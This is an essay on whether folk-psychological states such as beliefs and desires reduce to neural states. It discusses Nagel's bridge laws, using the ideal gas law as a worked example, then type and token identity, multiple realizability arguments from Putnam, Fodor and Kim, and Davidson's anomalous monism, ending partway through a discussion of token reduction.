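# Reducing mental states to neural states: types, tokens, and whether neural structure can mirror the rules of folk psychology

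## What does it mean to reduce a mental state to a neural state?

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and similar states. Someone who sees a neighbour running towards a bus stop will suppose that she wants to catch the bus and believes it is about to leave. Philosophers call the everyday theory behind such guesses *folk psychology*, and they call states such as beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes* because they are attitudes towards propositions (here, that the bus is about to leave). A neuroscientist could instead describe the neighbour in terms of cells, firing rates and connections. Whether folk psychology reduces to neuroscience is a question about how these two descriptions are related. Is her desire to catch the bus a state of her brain? Could neuroscience explain why everyday rules about beliefs and desires predict behaviour as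 well as they do?

### Folk psychology as a theory

People use these rules constantly but almost never state them. In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) wrote one out in full. It applies to someone who wants *p* and has no other desire that overrides this one. She believes that an action of kind *K* would bring *p* about and that she can do it, and she does not believe that she has a better way of getting *p*. Other things equal, the desire and the beliefs will cause her to do *K*.

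Each condition matters. If the neighbour thinks the next bus would get her to work just as early, or thinks she has no chance of catching this one, the rule no longer predicts that she will run. "Other things equal" allows for exceptions, such as a cramp in her leg. And since *p* and *K* are blanks, the rule is a pattern for infinitely many more specific rules.

Horgan and Woodward mean the word "cause" literally. They were writing partly against Daniel Dennett, who had treated beliefs and desires as idealised fictions, useful for predicting what people will do. Such fictions are compatible with nearly anything neuroscientists might find in the brain, but beliefs and desires can be causes only if something there does the causing.

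Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that the rules of folk psychology form a theory. Explaining or predicting an event requires at least rough laws, and people explain and predict each other's behavior remarkably well. He also argues that these laws have the same form as laws in physics. In physics, anything with mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*, whatever numbers stand in for the letters. In folk psychology, anyone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe *q* (barring confusion, distraction and so on), whatever propositions stand in for the letters. The only structural difference Churchland sees is that the physical law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, while the psychological law relies on logical relations between propositions.

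This way of thinking took hold around the 1970s, according to the philosopher Adam Morton, often under the influence of Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another, keeping only those that everyone knows and knows everyone else to know. He treated these platitudes as a theory, in which "pain" means whatever state plays the causal role they assign to pain. Lewis called the story that a prehistoric genius invented this theory a myth, and claimed only that mental words mean what they would have meant if the myth were true. He offered this as a working hypothesis and admitted that he had not tested it.

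Whether folk psychology is a theory still matters. If it is one, it could be false, or another theory might be able to explain it.

### Types and tokens

"Pain" can refer to a kind of state, as in "pain is common after surgery", or to a single occurrence, as in "the pain woke him at three". Ordinary talk of words and cars is ambiguous in the same way. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines leaving his daughter a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count kinds of word, and four if we count individual inscriptions. Philosophers call the kinds *types* and the individual instances *tokens*. The terms come from C. S. Peirce, who pointed out in 1906 that a page with about twenty *the*s contains, in another sense, only one word "the".

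The claim that mental states are neural states could mean either of two things. *Type identity* is the thesis that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of neural state. The stock example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* also uses, is that pain is the excitation of C-fibres, a class of nerve fibre. The argument does not depend on the physiology being right. *Token identity* is the thesis that each particular mental state, such as the pain that woke someone at three, is some particular physical state, whether or not each kind of mental state corresponds to a kind of physical state.

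Type identity is a stronger thesis than token identity. If pain as such is C-fibre excitation, then every individual pain is a case of C-fibre excitation, so token identity holds for pain. But token identity does not imply type identity. Every clock is some physical mechanism, but being a clock is not the same as being any one kind of mechanism, since some clocks have springs and others have quartz crystals. Many philosophers suspect the same is true of mental kinds, a possibility they call *multiple realizability*.

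### Deriving one theory from another

Identity theses are about states, but most of the debate has treated reduction as a relation between theories. On the standard account, given by Ernest Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961), one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. Nagel called the first the secondary science and the second the primary science, but the terms *target theory* and *reducing theory* are easier to keep apart. Here folk psychology is the target theory and neuroscience is the proposed reducing theory.

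Apart from some logically trivial cases, a valid deduction cannot introduce into its conclusion a term that its premises lack. If the target theory uses the word "temperature" and the reducing theory does not, the laws of the first cannot be deduced from the second alone. Nagel therefore required extra premises that connect the missing terms to terms of the reducing theory. Philosophers now call these *bridge laws*. He also required that the laws of the target theory follow from the reducing theory and these premises together. Nagel named the two requirements connectability and derivability, and he noted that the first does not guarantee the second.

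His main example was the physics of gases. The ideal gas law is

*PV* = *nRT*

where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas in moles, *R* a constant and *T* the absolute temperature. Experimenters can check it with a gauge, a piston and a thermometer, and need no opinion about molecules.

The kinetic theory starts from the other end, with a box of tiny particles obeying Newton's laws. UCF Pressbooks' *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* gives a short derivation. A molecule of mass *m* flies at speed *u* straight towards one wall and bounces back, so its momentum changes by 2*mu*. If the box has length *l*, the molecule returns to that wall after a time 2*l*/*u*. Dividing the one by the other gives an average force of *mu*²/*l*. Now add up the forces from all *N* molecules. They move in random directions, so on average only a third of each molecule's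 squared speed belongs to its motion towards and away from this wall. Divide the total force by the area of the wall to get the pressure, and the result is

*PV* = (2/3)*NE*

where *E* is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule (strictly, the energy of its travel from place to place, leaving out any spinning). Temperature appears nowhere in this equation.

Both laws have *PV* on the left. To compare the right-hand sides, count the gas in molecules instead of moles, which turns *nRT* into *NkT*, where *k* is the Boltzmann constant. The two laws then agree for every sample of gas provided that

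*E* = (3/2)*kT*

and this is the bridge law. Put it into the kinetic equation and (2/3)*NE* becomes (2/3)*N* × (3/2)*kT*, which is *NkT*, which is *nRT*. The old law has come out of the new theory. For a sense of scale, NIST's *Kelvin* page gives *k* as 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so a gas at 300 K, a warm room, has a mean energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. For one mole of gas at that temperature, both right-hand sides come to about 2,494 joules.

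### What sort of claim is a bridge law?

Nagel spent longer on the status of the extra premise than on the algebra, which is easy. The premise cannot be true just because of what its words mean, because people who say that the milk is at 10 °C are surely not asserting anything about the energies of molecules, and most of them know nothing about molecules in milk. It must therefore be a convention or a factual hypothesis, and Nagel thought that which one it is depends on how physicists set the theory out. If they can determine molecular energy only from thermometer readings, they have stipulated that the thermometer measures it, and no experiment could show them wrong. If they can also calculate the energy from other data, such as measurements of viscosity or heat flow, then whether temperature varies with it is a factual question.

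Suppose a neuroscientist defines "the neural state of wanting water" as whatever goes on in the brains of people who behave as if they want water. The link between the desire and the neural state is then true by definition, so it hardly counts as a discovery about desire. A bridge law connecting the two is informative only if the neural state can also be identified in some other way.

Redefining "temperature" to mean average molecular kinetic energy does not remove the need for the extra premise. Nagel called this move double talk, because the sentence that then follows from the kinetic theory has the same form as the old gas law but a different meaning. To recover the old law, one still needs the claim that the property thermometers measure is accompanied by temperature in the new sense. Nobody doubts that claim for gases, but the need for such a premise matters much more for minds. A neuroscientist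 who derived principles about neural states with exactly the same form as the prediction rules would still need a reason to think that those states are beliefs and desires.

Correlation is also weaker than identity. Nagel's 1961 premise was that temperature is *proportional* to mean kinetic energy, and the derivation needs nothing stronger. Identity theorists claim more, since dualists, who hold that mental states are not physical, can accept that pains and nerve firings always occur together. J. J. C. Smart, a founder of the identity theory, thought no experiment could decide between identity and one form of dualism that accepts this correlation, so he appealed to simplicity instead.

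Lewis thought we could deduce that a mental state is a neural state. Suppose a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body and describes what each of them did. The listeners later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and nobody else, did those things. They infer that X is Plum, rather than deciding to treat him as Plum for the sake of simplicity. Likewise, if "pain" means the state with a certain causal role, and physiologists find that a certain neural state has that role, then pain is that neural state. The argument is valid, but whether it is sound depends on the untested hypothesis about what mental words mean, and on physiologists finding something that fits the role.

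The bridge laws for folk psychology would also have to be systematic. Lewis suggested that belief is best thought of as one state relating people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers, rather than as a separate state for every proposition someone might believe. The gas equation pairs every number of kelvins with a number of joules. The bridge laws for belief and desire would each have to pair every proposition with a neural condition in a comparably systematic way. Neuroscience would then have to imply that a brain in the conditions paired with wanting *p*, believing that *K* brings about *p*, and so on down the list, tends to produce *K*.

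### If the reduction fails

A successful reduction preserves what it reduces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes most reductionists as conservative in this sense: if thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. Physicists kept the concept of temperature after they tied it to molecular motion. *Elimination* is the opposite outcome, in which the thing turns out not to exist. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory replaced that account, and nobody tried to identify phlogiston with anything in the new theory. Demons likewise disappeared from explanations of mental illness.

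Churchland argued that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination rather than reduction. In his view, it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how someone catches a ball on the run, it has barely improved since Sophocles' time, and its categories don't connect with the rest of natural science. He claimed only to have shown that elimination is a real possibility.

The first two complaints seem weaker than the third. Horgan and Woodward reply that nobody should demand in advance that a theory of deliberate action also explain sleep, just as it was a mistake to demand that early theories of light explain the psychology of vision. They add that everyday judgements about rocks breaking pots have also changed little in a thousand years, and that this does not make them false. The two sides agree more than one might expect on the third complaint, since Horgan and Woodward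 also think a smooth reduction is unlikely. But they deny that elimination follows from its failure, because folk psychology might be true even if it is never reduced.

Philosophers have defended that third outcome on different grounds. Dualists expect no reduction because they think the mind is not physical. Functionalists expect none because they take mental states to be positions in an abstract causal organisation, which many materials could embody. Donald Davidson held that every particular mental event is a neural event, but denied that any strict laws connect mental kinds with neural kinds. His position is token identity without bridge laws, and Horgan and Woodward's main charge against Churchland is that he never considered it. If it is even coherent, particular beliefs can exist, and have the effects folk psychology attributes to them, without a Nagelian reduction.

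In the gas example, both the kinds and the laws match. Temperature corresponds to a kind in the new theory, and the old law corresponds to a law about molecules. In brains, one match might hold without the other. Each sort of belief might correspond to its own neural kind, yet those kinds might interact in ways that break folk psychology's prediction rules. Or neural states might follow principles with the same structure as those rules, although the states playing each part differ from one person to the next. We therefore need to ask whether the same kind of neural state is present wherever there is, say, a desire for water. We also need to ask whether neural states are related to one another and to movement in the way that, according to the rules, desires and beliefs are related to one another and to action.

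## Does each kind of mental state match one kind of neural state?

The tidiest reduction would match each kind of mental state with a kind of neural state it is identical to. Philosophers began to defend identities of this sort in the 1950s. They abandoned the project rather suddenly in the late 1960s, and some now think they gave up too soon.

### The early identity theory

Articles by U. T. Place in 1956, Herbert Feigl in 1958 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959 brought type identity into modern philosophy. At the time, many philosophers thought logic alone ruled the idea out, because people can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains, and there is no contradiction in saying that someone is in pain while nothing is going on in their skull. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, accepted both points but denied that they ruled out identity. There is also no contradiction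 in saying that a man owns a table but no packing case, yet his table may be an old packing case. We have to look at the table to find out, because we can't learn this from the meanings of the words.

Place thought that correlation was not enough for identity. Tide levels correlate with the moon's phases, but nobody treats a record of one as a record of the other. Physicists identify lightning with a motion of electric charges because, Place argued, the moving charges explain the flash people see. A brain process would likewise have to explain what people report about their experience. Place thought this was easier than it looks, because someone who reports a green after-image has nothing green in his head. He is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at green light, so a physiologist only needs to show that the process behind his report is the sort that green light normally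 produces.

In the 2012 collection *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, Gozzano and Hill doubt that Smart's appeal to simplicity makes identity theory any likelier to be true. Dualists claim that mental properties are irreducible and identity theorists claim the opposite, and it isn't obvious which claim is riskier. Causation gives identity theorists a better argument. Pain makes people cringe, but cringing is a bodily movement, so presumably some brain state causes it. If pain is that brain state, the two are a single cause. If pain is something else, it is hard to see what it contributes to the cringing.

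Place did not extend this to beliefs. He thought that believing and wanting were dispositions to behave in certain ways, and that only sensations, mental images and the like called for an inner process. According to Gozzano and Hill, most advocates of type identity still leave beliefs out, but for a different reason, that beliefs generally involve things outside the skull. To believe that Cleopatra was of Macedonian descent is partly to stand in a relation to Cleopatra and to Macedonia. So even if every kind of sensation were matched to a kind of neural state, the states that appear in most of folk psychology's prediction rules would remain unmatched.

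### Putnam's octopus

The objection that defeated the theory nevertheless concerned pain. In a 1967 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam wrote that an identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that any creature is in when, and only when, it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of this state (Putnam thought that octopuses certainly feel pain), and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it. He allowed that evolution might have produced the same state everywhere, but he thought this an ambitious hypothesis. Since the theory covered every kind of mental state, a single kind that octopuses and mammals share, but that has different physical correlates in each, would refute it.

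Putnam instead identified pain with a functional state. Such a state can be defined by a table of instructions for a machine, in which each line gives a current state and an input, and specifies the machine's output and next state. A machine made of transistors and one made of cogwheels could follow the same table, and each would be in "state 13" whenever its physical state played the role the table gives to state 13. Putnam proposed that pain is a state of this sort, except that the instructions give probabilities. Philosophers say that whatever physical state plays the role *realizes* the pain.

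Many later writers stopped relying on the octopus and argued from possibility alone. If having a mass of 1 kilogram just is having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing could have one without the other. Likewise, if pain just is C-fibre firing, nothing could be in pain without C-fibres, so even the possibility of a silicon robot in pain would refute the theory. The argument's weak point is its assumption that we can know such a robot is possible. Leonardo could imagine people flying with birdlike wings, though this is physically impossible. Similarly, people who don't yet know what pain is may misjudge what could feel it.

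The version with real animals avoids this problem, but it assumes that octopuses feel pain. Gozzano and Hill ask how Putnam knew this. His argument needs octopus brains to differ from ours, so he must have relied on behaviour. But behaviour can mislead. Patients with blindsight lack normal conscious vision in part of the visual field but can still recognise which way an object there tilts. Viewers of a well-known film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Mary-Ann Simmel can hardly help seeing two triangles and a circle as chasing, hiding and bullying.

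This reply seems stronger for pain than for desire. An octopus's movements may not show whether it feels anything when it is injured. But if an animal seeks water, takes detours to reach it and stops going to a pool it has found dry, we have good reason to say it wants water, whatever it feels.

### Fodor's argument about laws

Putnam's former student Jerry Fodor turned the point into an argument about laws. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, starts with a law of psychology, economics or any other science above physics, which says that situations of one kind bring about situations of another:

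*S*₁ → *S*₂

To reduce a law *S*₁ → *S*₂ in Nagel's way, we need a law of the reducing science, *P*₁ → *P*₂, and two bridge laws linking *S*₁ with *P*₁ and *S*₂ with *P*₂. Fodor adds that *P*₁ and *P*₂ must be natural kinds, roughly the sort of thing laws are about. Many true descriptions don't pick out natural kinds. For example, many objects have moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such objects.

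His example is Gresham's law in economics, usually put as "bad money drives out good". Every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and in others someone signs a cheque. A physical description that covers them all will be a long list joined by "or", and since a law has to cover possible cases too, the list must include every kind of money there could be. The bridge statement then has the form

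*S* ↔ *P*₁ or *P*₂ or *P*₃ or …

Fodor denies that the whole list is a physical kind, even if each item on it is one. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. He does not think it is a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat, although this follows logically from the other two. If laws connect only kinds, then a statement with such a list on one side is not a law, and the reduction lacks the bridge law it needs. Every monetary exchange is still a physical event, but the kind "monetary exchange" does not match any one physical kind.

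Fodor expected psychology to be like economics. In 1974 he wrote that there were firm data for only the roughest correspondences between psychological and neurological kinds. He also pointed out that a brain might produce the same psychological result through many different neural processes, and that computers might come to share our psychology without having neurons. He did not claim that his argument was conclusive, because psychological and neurological kinds could have turned out to match.

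His picture also makes sense of the phrase "other things equal" in the prediction rules. Suppose that wanting water, together with the right beliefs, can be any of three neural conditions. Two of them lead by strict neural law to drinking, and the third does not. People in the third condition are then exceptions to the psychological rule, although no neural law has exceptions. We could remove the exceptions by giving each condition its own name, but we would lose the general rule about people who want water.

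The argument does depend on how strictly one reads "reduction". Fodor himself thought that the main point of reduction is to explain the mechanisms by which events come to obey the higher-level laws, and neuroscientists could do that one condition at a time. (Churchland's model, which asks for an image of the old theory instead of a match between kinds, is one attempt to take advantage of this.)

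### Narrower kinds

Identity theorists could also try to reduce human pain rather than pain in general. David Lewis and David Armstrong both took this approach. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, states it in general form, saying that within any one type of physical structure, a mental state occurs when and only when a certain physical state does. The bridge law for humans would then be "if *x* is human, then *x* is in pain if and only if *x* is in brain state *A*", and the law for dogs would have a different state in place of *A*.

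Physics offers a precedent. The bridge law for temperature in the previous section was a law about gases. Endicott (1993), in *Species-Specific Properties and More Narrow Reductive Strategies*, reports Churchland's observation that temperature is more complicated in solids, where molecules can only vibrate. A plasma has no intact molecules, and even empty space can have a temperature, which depends on the radiation in it. The usual conclusion is that temperature reduces separately for each kind of material, rather than that it is irreducible.

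Ned Block objected that this leaves out what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Kim answers that they share a causal role. Endicott thinks identity theorists who take this approach have replaced general psychology rather than reduced it, since they can use the bridge laws to derive a theory of human minds and a theory of canine minds, but not a general theory of minds. This loss may be tolerable for folk psychology, because people mostly use its prediction rules on other people. A neural account of why the rules work for humans would be a great achievement even if it didn't apply to dogs.

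Variation among human beings is a greater threat. Endicott cites evidence that some adults have language in both hemispheres, as children do until about the age of five, and that functions can move to another part of the brain after damage. He adds that the well-documented cases of localisation involve perception and language. Fodor wrote in 1983 that there is no known centre for *modus ponens*, the inference from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*.

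Armstrong responded by narrowing the kinds again, to pain in human beings of sort *X* and pain in human beings of sort *Y*. Endicott takes this narrowing further. If Sally's brain differs from other people's, we need a kind for Sally's pain. If her brain changes, we need a kind for Sally's pain at 2 a.m. on 27 April 1991. But that is a particular event, which can happen only once, so the type identity theory has become a token identity theory, which is Davidson's position.

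How far the match between mental and neural states must be narrowed is a factual question. Armstrong found it "truly bizarre" to suppose that the physiology of pain changes from one occasion to the next, and Endicott replied that the evidence of individual differences points that way. Kim argues that the narrowing must stop somewhere. For a mental state to occur when it should and not otherwise, engineers building a system with a given psychology would have to build in a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient for that state in that system. That seems right, but Kim allows the condition to be a list of alternatives, so the "or" that he removed between species can return within one individual. Unlike a bridge law for all adults, one that holds only for Sally this week would not support predictions about a stranger.

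### Jade

In his best-known argument, Kim accepts multiple realizability and asks what it implies for psychology. He compares mental kinds to jade, which people once took to be a single mineral but which is actually two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose we have records of millions of green jade samples, and every one turns out to have been jadeite. The records would be excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, even though each sample was a piece of green jade. Observing instances of a law normally gives us reason to expect the next instance to conform, but here it does not, because "jade is green" is really two laws joined by "and", one about jadeite and one about nephrite.

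Fodor supposes that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of a list of physical states, and that the list is too varied to figure in laws. Kim asks how pain can figure in laws if the list can't, since the two always occur together as a matter of law. If Fodor insists that pain can, he has to explain why the list can't, and without an explanation he has no objection to a bridge law connecting them. If he concedes that pain can't either, there are no laws of pain in general, only laws of human pain, reptile pain and so on. Kim draws the second conclusion. Fodor had used multiple realizability to defend psychology as a science in its own right, but Kim thinks it breaks psychology up into a separate theory for each type of structure.

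One could object that any kind can be written as a list. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but that doesn't undermine the generalization that emeralds are green. Kim agrees that the trouble comes from differences between the listed items, not from the word "or". So we need to know how much the realizers of a mental state differ. Several philosophers, including Block, have pointed out that they can't be completely different, because all realizers of pain, for example, must produce the effects that make something count as pain.

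I think this means Kim is right about some generalisations but not others. He imagines psychologists establishing that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. We shouldn't assume this holds for Martians with different wiring, because the causal role of pain doesn't guarantee it. But on Lewis's account of mental words, some rules help to define wanting and believing, such as the rule that someone who wants water and believes that turning the tap will provide it will, other things equal, turn the tap. A Martian state that didn't work this way would not be a desire for water, so we don't have to extrapolate the rule from humans to Martians. The drawback is that such a rule then seems less like a discovered law and more like a condition for having desires at all.

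### How much do brains really vary?

Both sides had mostly taken the variation for granted. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale suggested that philosophers had produced much of it by how they described the states. Philosophers use one coarse word, "pain", for whatever people and octopuses have in common, but distinguish the brain states in fine detail. That mismatch would make almost anything look multiply realized. Bechtel and Mundale argued that mental states map onto brain states much more systematically when both are described at a similar level of detail, and they thought that neuroscientists already work this way.

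The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example. Humans remember with the hippocampus, and bees with structures called mushroom bodies. Memory therefore seems to be one mental kind with two realizers, but "memory" is a very broad term. If we described in detail what people and bees each remember, and for how long, we might well find two psychological kinds, one for each structure.

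The danger is that anyone with enough freedom to adjust the grain can make mental and neural kinds match. Bechtel and Mundale would say that scientific practice sets the grain. That may be a good answer for a scientific theory of memory, but it is less helpful for folk psychology, whose grain is already set by everyday use. People apply "wants water" to toddlers, athletes and dogs. If scientists divided that state into several to fit what they found in brains, they would be reducing a successor to folk psychology.

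Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have tried to say which differences matter. On their account, a digital and an analogue watch are different realizations of a watch because they keep time by different mechanisms, but two analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths are not (*On Multiple Realization*, Blog of the APA, 2017). Two brains will always differ in some way, so the question is whether they perform the same function by different mechanisms.

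The recovery of language after a stroke is one of the better tests of whether mental and neural kinds match, and Maimon and Hemmo (2022) review the evidence in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?* In healthy people, the left hemisphere handles most language processing and inhibits the matching areas on the right, which show almost no activity during language tasks. Just after a severe stroke on the left, there is almost no activity on either side. Over about the first six months, the right-hemisphere areas become active during language tasks. After that, the patients who improve most tend to be those whose left hemisphere becomes active again while the right becomes less active. Some researchers think that continued dominance by the right hemisphere hinders recovery.

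Maimon and Hemmo argue that the middle stage is not multiple realization, although the same ability seems to appear in a new place. The right hemisphere restores language only to a limited extent, so the ability is not really the same. Its connections also existed before the stroke, which merely released them from inhibition. For the later stage, they cite a 2000 study by Rosen and colleagues, which found that activity around the damaged area in recovered patients had a similar layout to activity in healthy people. Patients who lose all the language areas of the left temporal lobe have severe and permanent deficits. So when the ability returns, much of the original neural machinery does too.

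I find this convincing against the idea that a spare region simply takes over, but it is weaker support for type identity. Maimon and Hemmo count two states as different realizers only if they share no relevant physical property, which is hardly possible for two patches of human cortex. The right-hemisphere connections existed beforehand, which explains how they could compensate so quickly, but not whether they process language in the same way as the left. Scans that show where the brain is active cannot settle that by themselves.

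Their other main example has a similar gap. Blind people use the primary visual cortex to read braille, and blindfolded sighted volunteers began to show the same activity within several days. The activity stopped almost as soon as the blindfolds came off, so the connections must already have existed. Maimon and Hemmo reason that if the braille readers' experience is a kind of vision, the same mental state goes with the same neural state. But "activity in the visual cortex" is a very coarse description, and touch and sight may well produce quite different patterns there.

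*Multiple Realizability, Identity Theory, and the Gradual Reorganization Principle* offers evidence for the other side from people who have vast brain damage, acquired gradually, and no measurable psychological deficit. An identity theorist can't reply that these people failed to recover the ability, and would have to say instead that the reorganised tissue does the same thing in the same way in a different place, as a person's two kidneys do. That is possible, but it has to be shown case by case. A test on which a patient scores normally may also miss differences in how he arrives at his answers.

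### Type identity today

Most philosophers remain unpersuaded by the identity theorists. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, looked at the 79 essays in a standard anthology and found fewer than six that seriously consider the view that multiple realization is false. They suspect that philosophers accept multiple realization because they compare minds to computers. The same word processor runs on very different machines, so if thinking is computing, it seems obvious that different brains could have the same thoughts.

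Polger and Shapiro question both steps. We can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer, and neuroscientists often use "computation" for whatever internal process explains a mental ability. Even if mental states are computational, they argue, we need a further argument to show that something other than a brain could perform the same computations. They conclude only that philosophers cannot take multiple realization for granted.

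Maimon and Hemmo go further and endorse a recent type identity theory called Flat Physicalism, which Hemmo developed with Orly Shenker. Hemmo and Shenker argue that multiple realization leads to dualism, because if the states that realize pain share no physical property that makes them pains, something non-physical must make them pains. A functionalist will answer that these states share a causal role. The argument therefore depends on whether playing the same role counts as sharing a physical property, which is close to what the two sides already disagreed about.

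Identity theorists also object to functionalism, and their objection is stronger for sensations than for desires. Gozzano and Hill point out that it is very hard to find a causal role that pain always plays. Paralysed people feel pain without being able to flinch, masochists seek it out, and people with pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but don't mind it. Perhaps, then, a state is a pain because of what it is like in itself, not because of what it does. That is much harder to believe about wanting a drink of water, because a desire that never disposed anyone to do anything, whatever they believed, would hardly be a desire. Gozzano and Hill defend type identity for sensations and for certain processes, such as the one by which the brain forms lasting memories, but they explicitly exclude beliefs and desires.

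## If every single belief is a brain state, has anything been reduced?

Suppose the neural state underlying one person's belief this morning never recurs, in her or in anyone else. Type identity is then false for beliefs, but this morning's belief could still be a brain state. Donald Davidson thought he could prove something close to this without evidence from neuroscience. One of his premises is that no laws connect mental and physical kinds, which most people had taken as evidence against identity.

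### Davidson's proof

Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) starts from three assumptions that seem to conflict. The first is that mental and physical events sometimes cause each other. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, his perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to sink her. The second is that whenever one event causes another, the pair is covered by a strict law, one with no exceptions and no "other things equal" clause. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

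The neighbour running for her bus notices that the driver is closing the doors, and this makes her legs move faster. A strict law must therefore cover the noticing and the movement. But that seems to require a strict law about noticing, and there are no such laws.

Davidson resolves the conflict by distinguishing events from descriptions of them. For him, an event is a dated particular that happens only once. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 and the cause of the destruction of Pompeii are one event under two descriptions. An event has the same effects however we describe it, but a law applies to it only under a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that brings down a bridge. If the explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day brought down the bridge, but describing it that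 way doesn't explain the collapse.

Let *m* be the neighbour's noticing and *p* the movement of her legs. The proof is then short:

1. *m* caused *p*.
2. So there is a strict law that covers *m* and *p* under some description of each.
3. That law can't describe *m* in mental terms. No strict law links the mental with the physical, and no purely mental law could be strict either, because too much from outside affects minds. Only physics promises a closed system of laws, so the law must be physical.
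4. So *m* has a physical description, which makes it a physical event.

Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because mental events are physical events, and anomalous because no strict law covers them under their mental descriptions. He located it in a fourfold classification:

| | Strict laws link mental and physical events | No such laws |
|---|---|---|
| Mental events are physical events | Traditional materialism | Anomalous monism |
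| Mental events are not physical events | Dualism with lawful correlations | Descartes's dualism |

The most contested assumption is that no strict laws link the mental and the physical, and Davidson admits that his arguments for it don't amount to a proof. He asks us to try to say in purely behavioural terms what it is to believe that there is life on Mars. Perhaps the believer says "yes" when asked whether there is. But he also has to understand English, take the sounds as a question and mean his answer, so each correction adds another mental condition.

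Davidson argues that we can't attribute beliefs one at a time. We look for a set of beliefs and desires that makes reasonable sense of the whole person. If the neighbour reaches the bus and then lets it leave without her, we revise our view of what she believed or wanted, based partly on what it would be rational for her to think. Rationality doesn't guide physical descriptions in this way, so Davidson concludes that mental and physical descriptions can never be tightly connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this step still lacks a clear argument, and so does his claim that every causal relation falls under a strict law.

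### What the proof leaves open

Even if the proof works, it doesn't establish which physical event the noticing was. Davidson accepts this, and thinks we can know that a mental event is identical with some physical event without being able to say which. Someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to predict a single mental event, described as mental.

The proof also doesn't mention neurons, so it doesn't show that the noticing was a *brain* event. It requires a description that fits strict laws, and neuroscience may never have such laws. Davidson later said that they would describe the distribution of forces and matter across a region much larger than the person whose action they cover. He eventually claimed only that "some physical description applies to each mental event". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out how weak this claim could be,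 since "occurred in the Milky Way" is a physical description of every thought anyone has ever had.

He did add that the mental depends on the physical, in the sense that two events can't be physically identical but differ mentally. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*. He also allowed that some long list of physical conditions, joined by "or", might happen to fit all the events of a given mental kind and no others. He denied only that such a match would be a strict law. He called his view a "bland monism" and doubted that it deserved the name of reductionism.

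### Reducing one belief

A token reduction would have to pick out the particular brain state. Kimbrough (1979), in *On the Reduction of Genetics to Molecular Biology*, looked for a form of reduction that doesn't require matching kinds. His example was the lactose operon, a group of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Geneticists had the complete nucleotide sequence of two of these genes, so if Nagel's conditions for reduction fitted anything in genetics, they should have fitted this case. Kimbrough argued that they didn't, and that biologists had instead partly reduced genetics token by token.

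Endicott, in *Reinforcing the Three ‘R’s*, sets out Kimbrough's scheme in four statements. *F* is a predicate of the target theory, *P* is a predicate of the reducing theory, and *a* and *b* name particular things. Slightly reworded, the statements are:

1. For some *x* and *y*, *x* is *F*, *y* is *P*, and *x* = *y*.
2. *a* = some *x* that is *F*.
3. *b* = some *y* that is *P*.
4. *a* = *b*.

Let *F* be "is a belief that the bus is about to leave" and let *P* be "is firing pattern 17", an invented label for some pattern of neural activity. Let *a* be the neighbour's belief at 8.14 on Tuesday, and *b* the activity in a certain network of her brain at that moment. Statement 1 means that at least one belief that the bus is about to leave is an instance of pattern 17. Statements 2 and 3 introduce her belief and her brain activity, and statement 4 means that the two are identical.

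A type identity theorist would want a bridge law instead, of the form "for *every* *x*, *x* is *F* if and only if *x* is *P*". Kimbrough's scheme has only "for some". Her belief on Wednesday and her husband's on Tuesday could both be pattern 40 without making any of the four statements false.

Statement 4 is still useful. Causation doesn't depend on how we describe events, so if *a* is *b*, then *a* causes whatever *b* causes. If physiologists traced the contraction of her leg muscles back to *b*, they would have shown that her belief moved her legs. Anyone who thinks beliefs are causes, as Horgan and Woodward do, should welcome that.

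But statement 4 doesn't follow from the other three. The neighbour could have a belief of kind *F* and an instance of pattern 17 at the same moment, even if the belief was some other activity. Endicott suggests, much as Lewis did, using causal roles to supply the missing step. His example is Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 hypothesis that the mechanism of human visual awareness is the oscillation of cortical neurons at 40 to 70 Hz. Suppose that having visual awareness is having something that controls how visual information reaches attention, short-term memory and behaviour, and that the oscillations do this. Then anyone with the oscillations has visual awareness, though other creatures might have it through some other mechanism.

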